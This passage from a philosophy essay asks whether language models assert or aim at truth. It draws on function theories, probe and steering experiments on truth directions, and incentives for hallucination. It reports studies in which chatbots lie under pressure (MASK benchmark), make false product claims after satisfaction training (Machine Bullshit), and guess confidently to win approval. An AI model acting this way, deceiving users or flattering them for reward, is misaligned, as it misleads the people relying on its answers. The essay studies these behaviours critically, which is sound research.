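So if models bullshit as the politician does, they assert. Hicks, Humphries and Slater refer in passing to the models' "assertions", which is consistent with their thesis. The weaker definitions, which a mindless machine can satisfy, don't help Borg either. Fisher chose the phrase about issuing content so that her case wouldn't depend on whether models are speakers who say things. A model that bullshits in her sense may or may not be asserting.

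Borg's supporters can say that she never relied on the notion of bullshit. The politician can care about truth and belongs to a practice in which people expect him to, and perhaps a model lacks both features. That would be a relevant difference, but the argument would then rest on the model's capacities or function, and calling its output bullshit would add nothing.

### From the training objective to the aim

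Borg, Shanahan and the three Glasgow philosophers all draw on the fact that language models predict words. Cappelen and Dever think that many such arguments commit what they call the "just an X" fallacy, which is much the same as Millière and Buckner's "redescription fallacy". A system that predicts text might also do other things, including aim at truth.

A more careful sceptic would add that prediction fully explains everything a model does, so there is no reason to mention any other aim. Cappelen and Dever reply with a dilemma. If what prediction explains includes understanding and answering questions, the sceptic has conceded that models do these things. If it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed from the start that they don't. But this dilemma leaves out a neutral description that both sides accept, which is that certain words appear on the screen after certain other words. The sceptic can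 claim, rightly or wrongly, that prediction explains this pattern without assuming anything about whether models understand or answer questions. Cappelen and Dever's stronger reply is that nobody has come close to giving the full explanation.

What a process selects for can be quite different from what its product aims at. Natural selection shaped the human brain by favouring those of our ancestors who left more descendants, but a woman doing a crossword is trying to think of a capital city with eight letters, not to leave descendants. Anyone who infers a product's aim from what the process selected for therefore needs a further reason.

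Borg's supporters might point to a difference between natural selection and training. Natural selection acts on whole lives, and many of a person's actions don't affect how many descendants she leaves. In pretraining, the developers' software directly scores the model's output, a probability for the next token, and adjusts the model's connections accordingly, over trillions of tokens. The output therefore has much less room to drift away from the objective. This makes Borg's conclusion more credible for models that have had no other training, but it doesn't show that a model that predicts well can't also aim to say what is true.

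The comparison with natural selection looks different when applied to the parts of an organism. Selection favoured reproduction, but the heart's function is to pump blood, because that is how hearts contributed to reproduction. By the same reasoning, the function of a part of a network would be whatever it did that reduced the loss. If some part reduced the loss by registering whether statements are true, that could be its function, even though truth doesn't appear in the formula for the loss.

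There is some evidence that language models have parts that track truth. Williams and Bayne describe an experiment on two of Meta's LLaMA models. The researchers found directions in the models' internal activity that tracked whether an input was true. When they shifted the activity along these directions, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This counts against the idea that truth makes no difference inside a model, but it doesn't yet establish that the function of these parts is to make the *outputs* true. A model that predicts both careless posts and reference works could use the same information to name Sydney as Australia's capital in a careless post and Canberra in a reference work.

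Cappelen and Dever go further and argue that training can give a whole model the aim of truth. They think ChatGPT got its aims from its developmental history rather than by evolution, since it has no ancestors, or entirely by design, since no programmer chose the strengths of its connections. Training strengthens the settings that score well and weakens those that score badly, much as selection does. The training texts are largely true because most of the millions of people who wrote them intended to say something true. Cappelen and Dever argue that a network trained to produce similar texts thereby acquires the aim of tracking the truth.

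The example of a photocopier raises a problem for this argument. If a library photocopies encyclopedias, the copies are largely true because people intended to write truths, but the copier's function is still to match the page. When the page contains a misprint, a copier that reproduces it is working properly. The invented example about Australia's capital suggests that pretraining is similar, since a model is scored against the text, and one that reproduces a popular error at the right rate scores better than one that corrects it. Cappelen and Dever can fairly say that a language model doesn't copy and often produces true sentences that nobody has written before. But if a model's history gives it an aim, that aim seems to be resemblance to human writing rather than truth wherever the two conflict.

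They also report that they asked ChatGPT whether it tried to give true answers, and that it said it always did. This reply is not evidence for either side, because a system that aimed only at plausible text would very probably say the same.

In her interview with Mölder, shortly before she says that a language model's operating aim is plausibility, Borg calls these models black boxes and says that nobody really knows what rules they operate under or what their internal states represent. If she is right about that, she can't be sure that they aim at plausibility, though she does know the objective on which developers trained them.

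Her second step is therefore most convincing for a base model, which developers have rewarded only for prediction. Butlin and Viebahn reach a similar conclusion in *AI assertion*, where they hold that models without fine-tuning don't produce outputs with the function of describing the facts. Their main reason for denying that today's chatbots make assertions is different, namely that nobody can sanction the chatbots. But the chatbot in example A has been through post-training, in which developers also reward answers for things other than matching human text, so we can't tell what it aims at from the prediction objective alone.

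## Can training give a language model the aim of saying what is true?

If language models can acquire functions, as hearts do, post-training might give a chatbot the function of saying what is true, whatever pretraining did. Philosophers recognise two standard ways for a thing to get a function, and neither obviously fits a language model.

### Functions from selection and from design

Natural selection gave the heart the function of pumping blood, not of making a thumping noise. Cappelen and Dever quote the philosopher Karen Neander, who defines an organ's function as, roughly, whatever earlier organs of its type did that led natural selection to favour the genes behind them. An orange juicer instead gets its function from its designers, who meant it to extract juice, and it keeps that function even if somebody uses it as a paperweight.

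Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that a new use gives a thing a new function only if somebody also reworks it for that use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but children started playing with it, and the manufacturer added colours and moulds to make it a better toy. The makers of WD-40 developed it to drive water out of machine parts. Many people now use it as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that the company ever changed the basic product to make it lubricate better. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that Play-Doh became a toy, whereas WD-40 is still just a water displacer.

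Some writers compare language models to Play-Doh because developers first train a model to predict text and then reshape it to answer questions, give advice and make jokes, so it is no longer only a predictor. This is a good reason to expect post-training to change a model's function. But their examples of the new objectives are satisfying the user and keeping an agreeable tone, and a model could acquire the function of pleasing people without acquiring the function of telling them the truth.

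### Descriptive functions

Butlin and Viebahn hold that, besides being open to sanctions, an asserter must produce outputs with descriptive functions, meaning that the outputs are supposed to match the facts. Base models fail this test, but their paper *AI assertion* allows that models fine-tuned for "groundedness" or "correctness" may pass it. Tuning for groundedness rewards answers supported by reliable sources, and tuning for correctness rewards right answers.

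Butlin had earlier doubted that prediction could connect a model's outputs to the world at all. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) traces his doubt to the pretraining task, which is to supply a missing word and so involves only language.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes a model's proximate function, which is predicting the next token, from any ultimate functions it serves by doing so. Similarly, someone typing up a weather report presses keys in order to report the weather. Fine-tuning might give a model an ultimate function of this kind. Suppose people label a model's outputs as true or false, and developers adjust the model to produce more outputs like those labelled true. Success then depends on what the world is like, at least insofar as the labels are correct.

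Much of this literature is about what a model's words or internal states represent, and some philosophers doubt that causal history explains this. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues for an alternative. Even if a theory of representation can do without etiological functions, which depend on causal history, Butlin and Viebahn still need something that gives an output the function of matching the facts, and how developers trained the model is the obvious candidate.

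### Cappelen and Dever's argument from training history

Cappelen and Dever make the bolder claim that training on ordinary human text already gives a model the aim of truth. They start from the similarity between training and natural selection and from the intentions of the people who wrote the training texts. Most of these writers meant to say something true, which caused their texts to be largely true, which caused the trained model to produce largely true text. But a model could produce true text without aiming to, so the conclusion depends on a further claim, that the writers' intentions are also part of what the model's aim consists in. Cappelen and Dever argue that the model's history makes it a producer of texts similar to the training texts, and because the intention to say what is true lay behind those texts, the model's own states aim to track the truth.

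Cappelen and Dever defend the idea that training can create aims by pointing to how philosophers arrived at the evolutionary account of functions. People already knew that some things had aims, and they looked for what could explain this. Cappelen and Dever want to do the same with language models, and they call it "unacceptably anthropocentric" to let evolution create aims but not training. A sceptic will object that this assumes language models have aims, which is the point in dispute.

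Grzankowski and colleagues offer better support for the idea that training can give a system an aim. Imagine a learner that picks responses at random and, whenever one succeeds, becomes more likely to pick it again. The same mathematics describes natural selection if we treat the probability of each response as the share of a population that behaves that way. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) draws a similar parallel for pretraining, in which settings that reduce prediction error tend to persist, as inherited traits do. The parallel makes it plausible that training can give a system an aim, but it also implies that a setting's function depends on what training kept it for, which may not be truth.

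Cappelen and Dever compare a model with a child who grows up among people who mostly tell the truth and picks up the habit from them. But people can also check what a child says against the world and correct her. If she tells her brother there is juice in the fridge, he can look inside and complain when there isn't any. Pretraining checks a model only against more text.

The training texts also include many that weren't written to say something true, such as fiction. Fiction isn't a serious problem for the argument. If intentions pass from writers to models, a model could inherit the aim of truth when it continues an encyclopedia and the aim of telling a story when it continues a novel. This would also help to explain the difference between examples A and C.

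Lies are harder to accommodate on the view that a model inherits its writers' aims. The writer of a fake hotel review intends to deceive travellers, so a model that continues the review should inherit that aim. A network trained entirely on one government's propaganda should likewise aim to deceive that government's citizens. Cappelen and Dever could accept these results, but then a model has whatever mixture of aims its writers had, and truth is only the most common of them.

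A writer who names Sydney as Australia's capital is still trying to say something true, but pretraining rewards a model for repeating the mistake.

### Truth or resemblance?

The comparison with a photocopier supports the rival view that pretraining selects a model only for producing text like its training texts, which happen to be mostly true. Philosophers of biology face a similar choice in describing frogs, which flick their tongues at flies and also at small dark pellets. The tongue-flicking is plausibly for catching flies, not dark specks, because eating flies kept frogs alive and swallowing specks that weren't food did them no good. In pretraining, a model's score improves when it matches the text, whether or not the text is true. By the same reasoning, the model's function is to produce text that resembles its training texts.

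Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the two descriptions would not coincide even if the texts contained no errors. Cappelen and Dever might have hoped that accurate enough texts would make them coincide.

Suppose that every training text that mentions a person's birthday gives the right date, and that a model has to predict the date in a text about somebody it has never come across. Its best strategy is to spread its probability evenly over the 365 possible dates, which gives a loss of about 5.9. A model that put 99% of its probability on "I don't know" and spread the other 1% over the dates would have a loss of about 10.5, because the text does give a date. Pretraining therefore favours the first model. But an answer sampled from that model's probabilities would be wrong 364 times out of 365, whereas the second model would answer "I don't know"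 99% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues prove a general result about such cases. They imagine a test in which half of the statements come from the error-free texts and the other half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test if we count it as accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. They then show that

rate of errors in the model's own output ≥ 2 × (rate of mistakes on the test) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of plausible errors) − δ

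The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the actual frequencies at that cut-off, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. The term before it is small for facts such as birthdays, which have 364 wrong answers for every right one. So if a base model can't tell true statements from false ones on some subject, it will also produce false ones. For facts that follow no pattern, the paper's rule of thumb is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training texts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

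"Why Language Models Hallucinate" denies that such errors are inevitable for every system. A program could look up answers in a fixed list, do sums with a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

Cappelen and Dever can fairly say that missing an aim is different from not having it. But in the birthday example, the model that gives the wrong date meets the standard that training applies better than the model that answers "I don't know." The aim of a base model as a whole is therefore better described as resemblance to its training text than as truth, even if some parts of the network have the narrower function of registering what is true.

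### Approval and correctness

Post-training changes what developers reward. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes how developers use people's rankings of rival answers to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model.

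DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that this process selects for sounding reliable. Raters tend to like full, confident, polished answers and to mark down "I don't know". DeVilling describes a commercial model that told a user it was 3:47 p.m. in Tokyo. When the user pointed out that it had no access to the current time, it apologised and agreed that it shouldn't have given a time. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), summarising research on the causes of false output, notes that raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

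Truth affects the reward when raters know it or check, so DeVilling's conclusion that it makes no difference is too strong. A rater who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia will mark down an answer that says Sydney, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Raters who neither know the truth nor check may still prefer a well-written falsehood.

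On a strict selection account, the model's function would still be to win approval, since approval earned the reward whether the answer was true or false. But post-training also involves design. A farmer who wants good sheepdogs might breed only from dogs that win herding trials. The judges sometimes give the prize to a showy dog that herds badly, but the farmer's dogs are still for herding, because that is why he uses the trials. Similarly, if developers ask raters to prefer true answers because they want a truthful model, a rater who approves a falsehood has made a mistake in the selection, and producing that falsehood isn't part of the model's function.

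The developers' aims matter more than Cappelen and Dever allow. They play down design because no programmer chose the strengths of the network's connections, but a farmer who breeds dogs doesn't choose their genes one by one either, and his purposes still count. If a company wanted only to satisfy its customers, its model might have a different function from one meant to say what is true, even if the training looked much the same.

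Training for correctness is clearest in mathematics and programming, where an automatic check can reward an answer for being right whether or not anyone likes it. But acquiring the function of getting sums right doesn't by itself give a model the function of naming capital cities correctly. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for functions that cover only particular subjects, and a chatbot may well have a descriptive function for some questions but not others.

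Williams and Bayne add that many of the ways people use chatbots depend on the outputs being informative often enough, and that this helps explain why chatbots continue to exist. That is true, but people also keep using chatbots that draft good emails and flatter their users, so chatbots' commercial survival is evidence that they have several functions.

### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Pretraining can explain where such answers come from. Kalai and colleagues think they survive later training because of the way developers test their models.

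Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so it does better by guessing even when *p* is only 1%.

One proposed remedy is to set a confidence threshold *t*, tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above it, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, and "I don't know" earns 0. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. If the model's confidence is *p*, its expected score for answering is then *p* − 3(1 − *p*). At 60% confidence this is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model does better on average by saying that it doesn't know.

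| Chance of being right | Expected score if a wrong answer costs nothing | Expected score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | Better choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | Abstain |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

One review of ten widely used tests found that nine marked answers simply as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, rates answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing some falsehoods. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the criticism to reward models that favour long and confident answers.

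A test that ranks finished models differs from a reward during training, but developers compete on these tests and so have a reason to keep the methods and models that score well. This account of the incentives is plausible, but the paper's evidence for it is a survey of tests, which doesn't show that models trained under different scoring stop guessing.

Even if they are right, these models could still aim at truth, because under this scoring only a right answer earns a point. A student who guesses in an exam wants to be right. But the scoring doesn't reward holding back when one doesn't know, which Williamson's knowledge rule demands. So a model selected in this way could have the function of producing true answers and still be badly adapted to the knowledge rule. It would fit even less well with Simion and Kelp's view that the function of assertion is to produce knowledge in hearers, since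 a lucky guess doesn't give anybody knowledge.

Guessing also matters to the force of an answer. When a quiz contestant blurts out "Canberra", nobody treats her answer as a claim to know, because everyone knows she may be guessing. Users of a chatbot that has learned to answer like a contestant don't expect its answers to be guesses. The invented reference in example B might have come from something like a guess, but the user sees a flat statement. That statement is still a claim, just as the estate agent's statement about the street was a claim although he had no idea whether it was true.

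### What developers say they want

If a model's function depends partly on its developers' purposes, their statements of those purposes are evidence of that function. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, intends the model to have. It states that "Claude only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true" (quoted in *Model Integrity and Character*, from the newsletter meaningalignment). Claude should also try to match its uncertainty to the evidence and sound reasoning.

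The word "sincerely" means that the rule doesn't cover every kind of speech. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentions what Anthropic calls "performative assertions", such as playing devil's advocate or speaking as another character. The line about Canberra in example C would presumably count as performative and the answer in example A as sincere, so Anthropic's rule depends on a difference in force between two outputs with the same words.

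Read literally, the quoted sentence requires only that the model believe what it says, so a model that believed Sydney was the capital of Australia could say so without breaking the rule. The requirement that the model's uncertainty be well founded does more to connect what it says with the facts, and also discourages the confident guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to a press report carried by Techyes, an earlier version of the Spec said that ChatGPT should give the same factual answer however the user phrases the question, and should politely correct a user who says something false. A model that followed these rules would sometimes have to displease the user, so OpenAI was at least not asking its models to seek approval alone.

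A company can't give its product a function just by announcing one. The makers of Play-Doh, for example, had to change their wallpaper cleaner, not just relabel it, to turn it into a toy. Askell and colleagues state that the constitution plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. If so, it is part of the model's design history, though the company's account of its own training doesn't show how well the training worked. Using the word "asserts" also doesn't settle whether Claude asserts anything, since a developer could use the same word about a machine that had no beliefs.

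### Whose aim is it?

A sceptic might accept all this and reply that the aim of truth belongs to the developers, but an aim can come from the developers and still belong to the model. A juicer's function comes from its designers' intentions, yet the juicer itself has the function and is defective if no juice comes out. The publisher of an encyclopedia wants its entries to be true, but nobody thinks that the printing press has the function of producing truths, because nobody has built or adjusted it to print truths rather than nonsense. A chatbot resembles the juicer to the extent that its developers have adjusted the network itself to give true answers.

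The aim may also belong only to a character. Anthropic writes of its vision for "Claude's character", and a character can have aims that the text about it lacks. Sherlock Holmes aims to catch murderers, but the books about him don't. If Claude is truthful only in the way that Holmes is a detective, the answer in example A is a line written for an honest character and is more like example C than it seems. This description fits a base model with a hidden preface introducing a knowledgeable AI agent well, because nobody has rewarded that model for making the agent's answers true.

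The comparison with Holmes is less apt after post-training. Arthur Conan Doyle's stories didn't succeed or fail according to whether Holmes was right about tobacco ash. Developers do reward a network when the answers it gives as the assistant are correct, at least where they or their raters can tell. To that extent, making the assistant's factual answers true is part of the network's own function. It doesn't apply when a user asks for a story, but a schoolteacher is also free to say false things in the school play. (Whether the network, the whole system or the character would then be the speaker is a further question.)

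Such a function still wouldn't be enough to make a chatbot an asserter. A thermometer has the function of showing the right temperature and is defective if it fails to, but it doesn't assert that the room is at 19 degrees. Butlin and Viebahn agree, so a descriptive function is only one of their two requirements for assertion.

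## What do experiments show about whether models track truth and report it?

A network could contain information about whether a sentence is true and never use it to answer questions. It could also use this information most of the time and still give a false answer when the user would prefer one. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether a model contains this information, whether the information affects its answers, and whether those answers stay the same under pressure to say something else.

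### Looking for truth inside a network

As a language model processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to use these numbers to tell true sentences from false ones. They give the model sentences they know to be true or false, record the activations at the end of each, and look for a weighted sum of the numbers that is high for true sentences and low for false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction.

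Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tried several ways of finding such a direction in three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. In the simplest, they averaged the activations for the true sentences (μ⁺) and for the false ones (μ⁻) and took the difference:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

One study used plain statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the two larger models tested, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate at telling correct Spanish translations from incorrect ones.

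Even if Borg is right that plausibility is the norm for these models, the truth probes detected more than how likely a sentence was. Negated sentences help to separate truth from likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63 across negated sentences about cities and −0.89 across negated translations. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text that stated no facts and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on some sets of statements, especially where the true ones tended to be improbable. It is therefore hard to maintain that a model registers only plausibility, though Borg could still say that its *outputs* should be judged only by their plausibility.

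It is less clear that the probes had found truth. In 2023, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that an earlier set of probes failed on sentences containing "not", which a probe that had found truth should handle. True statements also tend to be commonly believed and easy to verify. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate these features from truth, because all their statements were simple and uncontroversial. A better test would use true statements that most people think are false.

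Later work explains part of the trouble with "not". In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of four post-trained models from Meta and Google. They scored each probe by how well it ranked true statements above false ones, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is exactly backwards. In a Llama model with 32 layers, probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 they scored about 0 on negated sentences, ranking false ones above true ones. The problem was gone by the middle layers. The early layers apparently represent something about the wording, and only later layers represent truth in a way that also works for negated sentences.

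The probes also did badly when the model had to keep count. One type of statement was "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82 on them, but a probe trained on similar statements about two cities scored 0.57 on the five-city ones. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

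Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual sentence also changed the truth direction, leaving it almost at right angles to the original one. This counts against the idea that a model represents truth in a single way that researchers can read in any context. But the question did not make the probes generally worse. With questions like this in front, a probe trained on one-step sums perfectly separated true from false statements about cities.

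*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) is more encouraging about generalisation. It reports that consistent truth directions appear only in capable models, and that probes trained on simple statements also work on their logical variants and on question answering. The largest model Poulis and colleagues tested had about nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so some of the failures they found may not occur in larger models. They also looked only for directions at the last token, so a network could encode the truth of harder statements in a way their probes would miss.

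### From the network to the answer

A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model uses it by changing the activations. They gave the model two Spanish translations, each labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a third for the model to label. As the model processed the third, they added the truth direction to its activations if the translation was false, and subtracted it if it was true.

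The effect was measured on a scale where 0 means that the change made no difference and 1 means that the model labelled false statements as true with as much confidence as it normally gave to true ones. For example, suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and the change raises the figure for false statements to 0.4. That is a rise of 1.2 out of a possible 1.6, so the effect is 0.75.

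Using a direction learned from sentences about cities and their negations to make false statements look true had an effect of 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.81 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Using it to make true statements look false had effects of 0.97 and 0.95. A direction learned from geography changed how the models classified statements about Spanish vocabulary, which is good evidence that the models used whatever the direction represents.

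However, a direction learned from merely likely and unlikely text also had an effect of 0.70 in the smaller model, and Marks and Tegmark couldn't fully explain why. Labelling a sentence also differs from answering a question. Nobody has shown that a network must use the same knowledge for both, as a schoolteacher does when marking "Canberra" correct in an exam and when answering a pupil who asks. Poulis and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Kevin Liu and others that documented cases where a probe disagreed with the model's own answer.

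In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) argues that a chatbot's knowledge never guides what it does. His main example is a chatbot that states the rules of chess perfectly and then makes an illegal move. He also imagines texts that describe the rules wrongly but record games played by the real ones. A model trained on these texts would learn to state the wrong rules and play by the right ones, and next-token prediction would give it no way to detect the conflict. Broersen concludes that prediction provides no mechanism connecting what a chatbot says with how it behaves, and that more training won't create one.

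The thought experiment shows that training needn't produce such a connection, but it leaves open whether training on ordinary texts sometimes does. In ordinary texts the rules and the games agree, so a network that used one to predict the other might predict both better. Marks and Tegmark's intervention is also some evidence that information inside a network can guide what it produces.

Broersen makes an exception for telling the truth. He sees no gap there between a chatbot's knowledge and its behaviour, because its true statements are his evidence that it knows things. He must therefore assume that a chatbot's statements can be taken at face value, which is doubtful if it gives one answer to a neutral question and another to a user who wants to hear something false.

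### Honesty under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure honesty separately from accuracy. A chatbot that tells anyone who asks that Sydney is the capital of Australia is inaccurate, but it may be honest. If a chatbot normally answers "Canberra" but writes "Sydney" in a brochure for a Sydney hotel, it is being dishonest, even though its usual answer is accurate. Ordinary factual tests can't distinguish dishonesty from ignorance, so a model can look more honest just because it gets more facts right.

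The benchmark contains 1,500 examples. In each one, the researchers give the model a prompt that creates a reason to say something false. They also ask about the same fact three times in neutral prompts, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. Another language model identifies the claim in each answer, and a program then compares the claim made under pressure with the belief. A contradiction counts as a lie, but an evasive answer doesn't, and neither does a false answer from a model with no consistent belief.

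Across 30 models, lying was common. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5%, DeepSeek-V3 in 53.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. None of the leading models was openly honest in more than 46% of examples. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power were usually more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates don't describe the chatbots people use in late 2026.

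The automatic scoring seems fairly reliable, since it agreed with human labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. Ren and colleagues also followed up GPT-4o's answers with a question designed to remove the pressure, asking in effect whether the model had told the truth. Excluding evasive answers, its replies matched the benchmark's verdicts 83.6% of the time.

It is harder to say whether the contradictions are lies. Ren and colleagues adopt a definition on which a liar must intend the hearer to believe the false statement, but they didn't test for this intention. They relied instead on scenarios in which the text could plausibly mislead someone. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises the six kinds of prompt in the benchmark. Some ask the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, or to write disinformation on request. A model that complies resembles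 a speechwriter who drafts a minister's false denial. The minister makes the claim, though the speechwriter may be doing something wrong. In other prompts, the model speaks for itself, as when it must admit or repeat a falsehood it produced earlier. No single kind of prompt accounts for a disproportionate share of the lies, so the speechwriter cases can't explain the whole result.

A sceptic's simpler explanation is that the model produces whatever text suits the setting. A neutral question calls for a fact, while a company's press statement calls for good news, so the two outputs sometimes conflict. The benchmark can't rule this out, because what it calls a belief is also an output. But the sceptic has to explain why the neutral answers agree with one another, and do so more often in larger models.

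### Training for satisfied customers

An experiment on shopping assistants closely resembles the case of the estate agent who calls every street quiet. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested two small Llama models before and after training that rewarded them for satisfying the user. In each of 3,600 scenarios, a customer wants a product with a certain feature. The assistant is privately told that the cheapest product has the feature, told that it lacks it, or not told either way. The results for one of the models were as follows.

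| Assistant's information about the feature | Claims that the product has it, before training | Claims that the product has it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To measure indifference to truth, Liang and colleagues devised a Bullshit Index. It compares the probability *p* that the model gives to a statement, which they obtain from a multiple-choice question, with whether the model then claims that the statement is true:

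index = 1 − |*r*|

*r* = (average *p* of statements claimed true − average *p* of statements claimed false) ÷ σ × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here σ is the standard deviation of *p*, *q* is the share of statements the model claims are true, and *r* is a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose a speaker gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If she honestly claims that the first two are true and the others false, *r* is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If she lies about all four, *r* is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01. If she claims that only the first and last are true, the average probability is 0.5 both for the statements she calls true and for those she calls false, so *r* is 0 and the index is 1. These results match Frankfurt's contrast between liars and bullshitters. But the formula gives no value for a speaker who calls every statement true, because it needs some statements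 called false for comparison, even though such a speaker would be an obvious bullshitter.

After training, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The models' estimated beliefs worsened much less than their claims did, and Liang and colleagues conclude that training made the models less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. This supports DeVilling's argument that rewarding approval selects for sounding reliable. But the assistant in the table hadn't become completely indifferent to the truth, since it still claimed the feature more often when the product had it.

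Some of the harm came from true sentences. An assistant that mentions an investment fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks can follow a rule to say only what is true and still misinform the customer. Liang and colleagues call this paltering, and after the training it was associated with nearly twice as great a loss to customers as before.

Other kinds of post-training may not have these effects. The developers of these two models rewarded immediate satisfaction in a simulated shop rather than correctness. The rise was also much smaller outside the shop. On 2,400 scenarios involving 100 kinds of assistant, the four forms of bullshit in the study became about 8 to 10 percentage points more common. Another language model classified the responses, and human judges in a validation study agreed about what counted as bullshit only slightly more often than they would by chance.

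### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining" could easily be true, although nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that someone who asserts that it is raining represents herself as believing it, and the second half of the sentence denies that she does. The absurdity disappears if she is only reading the words aloud. Moore's paradox therefore tests whether someone understands what assertion requires of a speaker, as well as what the words mean.

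In October 2026, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (*Assertion and Belief*) asked 12 models whether it made sense for a woman called Robin to say things like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Eleven of the models came from the Qwen, K2-Horizon and Gemma families, and the other was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Overall, the models accepted such sentences less often than coherent ones and more often than contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference. But when Robin was reading from a worksheet, acceptance of such sentences rose by 53 percentage points for models that reasoned before answering and by 40 for models that didn't. Acceptance of an ordinary coherent sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

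Zheng and colleagues then asked what sort of speaker the models expect Robin to be. They described 12 situations, which varied in the facts, Robin's evidence, her beliefs, and whether she was asserting anything. For each situation, a model rated how likely she was to make a claim, deny it, say that she didn't know, or utter Moore's sentence. They compared the ratings with four candidate types of speaker. Three of the situations are enough to distinguish these types. In this table, Moore's sentence is "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that."

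| Candidate speaker | The skywalk is safe, but Robin has no evidence and no opinion | It is safe and her evidence shows this, but a feeling makes her believe it isn't | It isn't safe, but she has to read aloud notes saying that it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says anything that is literally true | Could say it | Could say it | Couldn't say it |
| As above, but can also read out or act falsehoods | Could say it | Could say it | Could say it |
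| Asserts only what her evidence justifies | Couldn't say it | Could say it | Could say it |
| Asserts only what she believes | Couldn't say it | Couldn't say it | Could say it |

The speaker who asserts only what she believes was the best match for the Qwen and Gemma families and for Claude Haiku 5.5. When the K2 models reasoned first, the speaker who relies on evidence matched them equally well. In the skywalk case, nearly all the models answered that Robin might say "The skywalk isn't safe", which is false and goes against her evidence.

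The question was how likely Robin was to say something, so this is not necessarily a view about what she *ought* to say. Someone who accepts Williamson's knowledge rule could make the same prediction, because sincerely mistaken people tend to say what they believe. The study also didn't include a speaker who asserts only what she knows.

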